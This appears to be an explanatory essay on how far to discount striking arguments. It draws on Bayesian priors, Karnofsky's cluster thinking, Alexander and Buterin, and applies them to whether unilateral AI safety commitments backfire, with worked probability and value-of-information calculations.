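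His simplest example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97 under this formula, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. A beer needs many enthusiastic reviews to score close to five stars, because a few raise it only slightly above average.

Karnofsky applied the formula for a normal prior and normal errors to charities, with the mathematics worked out by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Suppose the value of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X. If the claim is so rough that its standard error is also X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. When uncertainty grows as fast as the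 promised benefit, a larger claim deserves less weight.

Many people instead assume that a claim is almost certainly worthless and multiply its promised value by a small probability. If they give a claim of value X a 99.99% chance of being worthless, they still value it at 0.0001 × X, so anyone can overcome the discount by promising more. Karnofsky's version avoids this by using a normal prior, but Ord replied in the comments that a normal prior is wrong for such extreme cases. The shape of the prior's tails matters here, as it does for extreme measurements.

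Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his formula. He required more evidence when somebody asked more of him, and he gave extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated kinds of analysis supported. He also worried that relying on intuition could become an excuse for believing what one wants.

### One chain of reasoning or many rough views

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person puts everything into one chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several points of view, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limit the weight of any uncertain one.

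Someone might calculate that charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important as charity A's, while charity A seems better run. If the choice rests on a single calculation, charity B wins because of that number. A cluster thinker might give the importance of the goal and the quality of management equal weight, because a number that large is more likely to come from a mistake in the model than from a real difference. Karnofsky admitted that this can look strange, but he thought it led to better decisions, since a missing step or an overconfident guess can ruin a long chain of reasoning.

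He compared the problem to being drunk and thinking of a clever reason to jump from a height. A drunk person who tries to correct their reasoning uses the same impaired judgment to do it. A rule against unusual and dangerous actions, however good the reasons for them seem, offers better protection.

Cluster thinking also has drawbacks, and Karnofsky thought the world as a whole needed more sequence thinking. Sequence thinking produces original ideas, exposes assumptions to criticism, and leads to deeper understanding with study. He had been slow to accept several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks. They had looked to him like naive chains of logic, and he had not realised how much work others had already done on them. Before discounting a striking argument, a reader should therefore find out how much research is behind it.

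### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

Scott Alexander goes further in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him completely convincing. Then he found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other eccentric historians, whose theories seemed just as well supported but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should trust the professors.

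Alexander's reasoning follows from the rules of probability. Suppose one in five arguments on some subject is sound, and a listener finds 80% of the sound ones convincing. If the listener also finds 80% of the unsound ones convincing, a convincing argument still has only a 20% chance of being sound. The chance rises to 33% if the listener finds 40% of the unsound ones convincing, and to 67% if the listener finds 10% of them convincing. How convincing an argument feels is therefore useful evidence only to someone who usually rejects unsound ones.

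People in AI safety can rarely measure this ability because few strategic questions are settled. One rough test is to read the best arguments on both sides of an old dispute and see whether each seems decisive. Alexander applies his rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people ignore it, because only they can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong.

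The optimizer's curse makes convincing arguments even less reliable. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal thinking about where to donate also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option. A reader who acts on the most persuasive of ten essays has also chosen the option that looked best, and should expect that essay's argument to be weaker than it looks.

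In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed judging a style of argument by how hard it would be to misuse it to defend a conclusion already chosen for other reasons. His reason is that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." He recommends holding some principles that clever reasoning cannot override, and avoiding jobs and investments that reward particular conclusions. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress towards fully autonomous AI.

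By this test, "if we don't do it, somebody worse will" is a weak style of argument, because people can use it to justify selling weapons, building dangerous AI or abandoning a safety promise. The claim is sometimes true, though, so an argument that fails Buterin's test can still have a true conclusion. But its familiar form gives little reason to believe it, so the listener should look for specific evidence about who the rivals are and what they would do.

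### Objections to discounting

Critics can object that the result depends on a made-up prior. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or 100. Its formula ranks a beer with ten five-star reviews below the beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, but if the site added only one average review, the beer with ten reviews would rank higher. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's 2011 post, found the same problem with charities. He took an estimate that some health charities could save a life for $100 and assumed that this was among the best 5%. The typical cost of saving a life would then be about $4,500 if most charities' results differed by up to a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differed by only a factor of ten.

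Taking an estimate literally still amounts to using a prior, one that treats every possible value as equally likely. It is more useful to try several priors and see whether the decision changes. In the policy example, if the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, replacing the listener's earlier estimate of 30% with 20% or 60% gives a 62% or 78% chance that the policy does harm. Anyone who would oppose a policy that is more likely than not to do harm should oppose this one in both cases. If the argument has only a 40% chance of being sound, the results are 48% and 72%, so the decision depends on the prior, and choosing it deserves more work.

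A more specific complaint is that nothing in history resembles advanced AI, so any reference class is unfair. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, responded by collecting several sets of past events that might plausibly be compared to an AI takeover or to human extinction caused by AI. He used them to build a provisional prior and encouraged readers to adjust it by intuition. Using several classes at least shows how much the answer depends on which class is chosen.

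The objection that AI is different from past cases is stronger for some claims than for others. Electricity and television never replaced human thinking, but that is poor evidence that AI won't, because AI has an obvious way to do so. Claims about whether companies will keep costly promises have many more precedents, even when the companies make AI. Someone who rejects a comparison should be able to name the difference that matters. Otherwise, "AI is different" could be used to dismiss any track record. Even a valid objection would not justify returning to full confidence, because an argument with no precedents has less evidence behind it.

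Discounting new arguments can also protect old ones that have hardly been tested. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel said that the published case for catastrophic AI accidents came mostly from one book and a set of essays, and that few sceptical experts had criticised it in detail. He also warned about "justification drift", in which a community keeps its conclusion while its reasons change.

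The solution is to discount the old argument first. Suppose an old argument persuaded the listener that the policy had only a 10% chance of doing harm. If that argument had a 50% chance of being flawed, and the listener would otherwise have had no idea either way, the estimate should have been 30%. Now suppose a new argument has a 40% chance of being sound and, if sound, implies a 90% chance of harm. Starting from 30% gives a new estimate of 54%, but starting from the undiscounted 10% gives 42%. At 42%, the listener would keep supporting the policy only because the old argument came first.

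An argument that has survived criticism should be discounted less than one that nobody has checked. How much less depends on how likely the critics were to find a flaw. In the earlier example of 100 claims, surviving a capable opponent cut a 40% chance of failure by more than half. Approval from friendly readers is much weaker evidence. If 40% of arguments are flawed, and friendly readers approve 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones, their approval lowers the chance of a flaw only to 36%. A listener should skip this adjustment if the 40% already comes from arguments that passed such a test.

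### Do unilateral safety commitments backfire?

The argument that unilateral safety commitments backfire is a good case for a full calculation because it is striking, influential and unresolved. A unilateral commitment is one company's promise to hold back until its safeguards are ready, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic warns that if a company paused, careless competitors would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen."

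The argument directly supports a conclusion about pausing, but a conclusion about promises needs more steps. The company would have to reach a point where the promise required a pause, and then pause instead of finding an exception. Its competitors would have to continue at nearly full speed. The resulting harm would have to outweigh any good the promise had done by then, such as getting safeguards built earlier or leading other companies to adopt similar policies.

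Let X be the claim that such a promise increases the overall risk from AI. Suppose X has a 90% chance of being true if the argument is sound and a 30% chance if it is flawed. The 30% is a judgment. It is below half because Anthropic's promise led to better safeguards, but well above zero because the promise also gave staff a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

The natural reference class is earlier strategic claims about AI companies, but their reversal rate is too uncertain to use alone. Other fields supply a low, a middle and a high rate. The low rate is 16%, the share of famous medical claims that later studies contradicted. The middle rate is 40%, the share of established medical practices that failed when researchers tested them. Similarly, security officials were wrong about 42% of the statements they rated 90% likely. The high rate is 67%, because later evidence contradicted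 four of six famous non-randomized medical studies. That is a very small sample, but those studies, like the argument, had no experiment behind them. If flawed arguments in these classes also had true conclusions 30% of the time, the three rates imply that 10%, 50% and 95% of the arguments were flawed.

These figures can be adjusted for features of this argument, such as how surprising it is. In the 2015 psychology replications, a finding from the more surprising half had roughly 1.5 times the average odds of failing. The calculation makes no adjustment for surprise here, because the argument that a safety promise could increase danger describes a familiar collective action problem. A comment on *responsible scaling policy v3* quotes Karnofsky's own earlier warning that responsible companies might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rush ahead.

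Claims that nobody can check against events need an adjustment, because mistakes in them last longer. The calculation multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1.5 for the low and middle rates. It leaves the high rate unchanged because that rate comes from studies with weak evidence and so already reflects part of the problem.

The people making the argument also have an interest in it. Dropping the promise left Anthropic free to keep developing AI, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. But some people without that interest partly agree. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a response from someone who wants Anthropic to stop scaling its models but thought that stopping because of the old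 policy would look like self-sabotage. The calculation therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1.5 for interest, when it might otherwise have doubled them. Both factors of 1.5 are based on judgment.

| Reversal rate | Chance of a flaw before adjustment | Chance of a flaw after adjustment | Chance that the commitment increases risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% | 69% | 48% |
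| 67% | 95% | 97% | 32% |

A listener who started at 30% and took the argument at face value would move to 90%. Allowing for the record of similar claims, the listener would instead end up between 32% and 78%, with a middle estimate of 48%. Most of the spread comes from the choice of reference class, since the three classes would give 84%, 60% and 33% without the adjustments. Starting at 15% instead of 30% would lower the middle estimate to 38%, and starting at 50% would raise it to 62%.

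Moving to the middle estimate is a substantial change of mind, although it leaves the claim about as likely to be false as true. New evidence could still change the estimate considerably. The argument would be much weaker if competitors slowed down during one company's pause or governments used the time to act, and somewhat stronger if competitors took the lead and then weakened their own safeguards.

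### Acting before the question is settled

A listener at 48% may still have to decide what to do. Karnofsky suggested in 2014 that promoting a new idea so that others can test and improve it is often worthwhile, even though most new ideas are flawed at first. Quietly acting on such an idea may do more harm than good. His example was GiveWell's early recommendations, which relied on over-optimistic estimates of the cost of saving a life. He thought supporting them had been valuable mainly because it helped GiveWell grow and improve.

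How much confidence an action needs depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose a company is considering dropping a pause commitment. Dropping it would do 10 units of good if the commitment increases risk, and 15 units of harm if it doesn't. Some of that harm would be hard to undo, because people would have less reason to trust the company's next promise. Dropping the commitment is worthwhile only if the commitment has more than a 60% chance of increasing risk. The range of 32% to 78% includes that threshold, so the calculation doesn't show whether the company should drop the commitment.

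Suppose the company can run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and that it initially puts the chance that the backfire argument is right at 48%. If the test supports the argument, that chance rises to 79% and the company should drop the commitment. If the test goes the other way, the chance falls to 19% and the company should keep it. The table shows how much the option of testing first adds to the expected result, before subtracting the cost of the test.

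| Chance that the commitment increases risk | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | Drop it | 1.1 units |
| 48% | Keep it | 2.3 units |
| 32% | Keep it | 0.5 units |

Giving up 1 unit to run a test is clearly worthwhile at 48%, barely worthwhile at 78%, and not worthwhile at 32%. Tests are most valuable when the decision is close and a wrong choice would do a lot of harm. If the company could restore the commitment later without losing anything, it could drop the commitment and see what happened.

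Companies can also make commitments in stages. A company could promise to delay only its next model, for a fixed number of weeks, and publish what happened before deciding on a longer promise. It could also promise to pause for longer if its main competitors do the same. Anthropic's six-week delay offers some information, because outsiders can see whether competitors speed up and whether customers leave, but it is too short to be a strong test of the original argument.

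An irreversible decision with very high stakes needs more checking than an ordinary one. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves further study, while the same chance of a house fire does not. They recommend testing an argument's predictions on smaller and more common events, having others reproduce the analysis independently, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. A company considering a permanent change to its safety policy could do all of this before deciding. It should also write down in advance which results would change its decision. Otherwise both sides may claim afterwards that events proved them right, as happened in the dispute over GPT-4 and human values.
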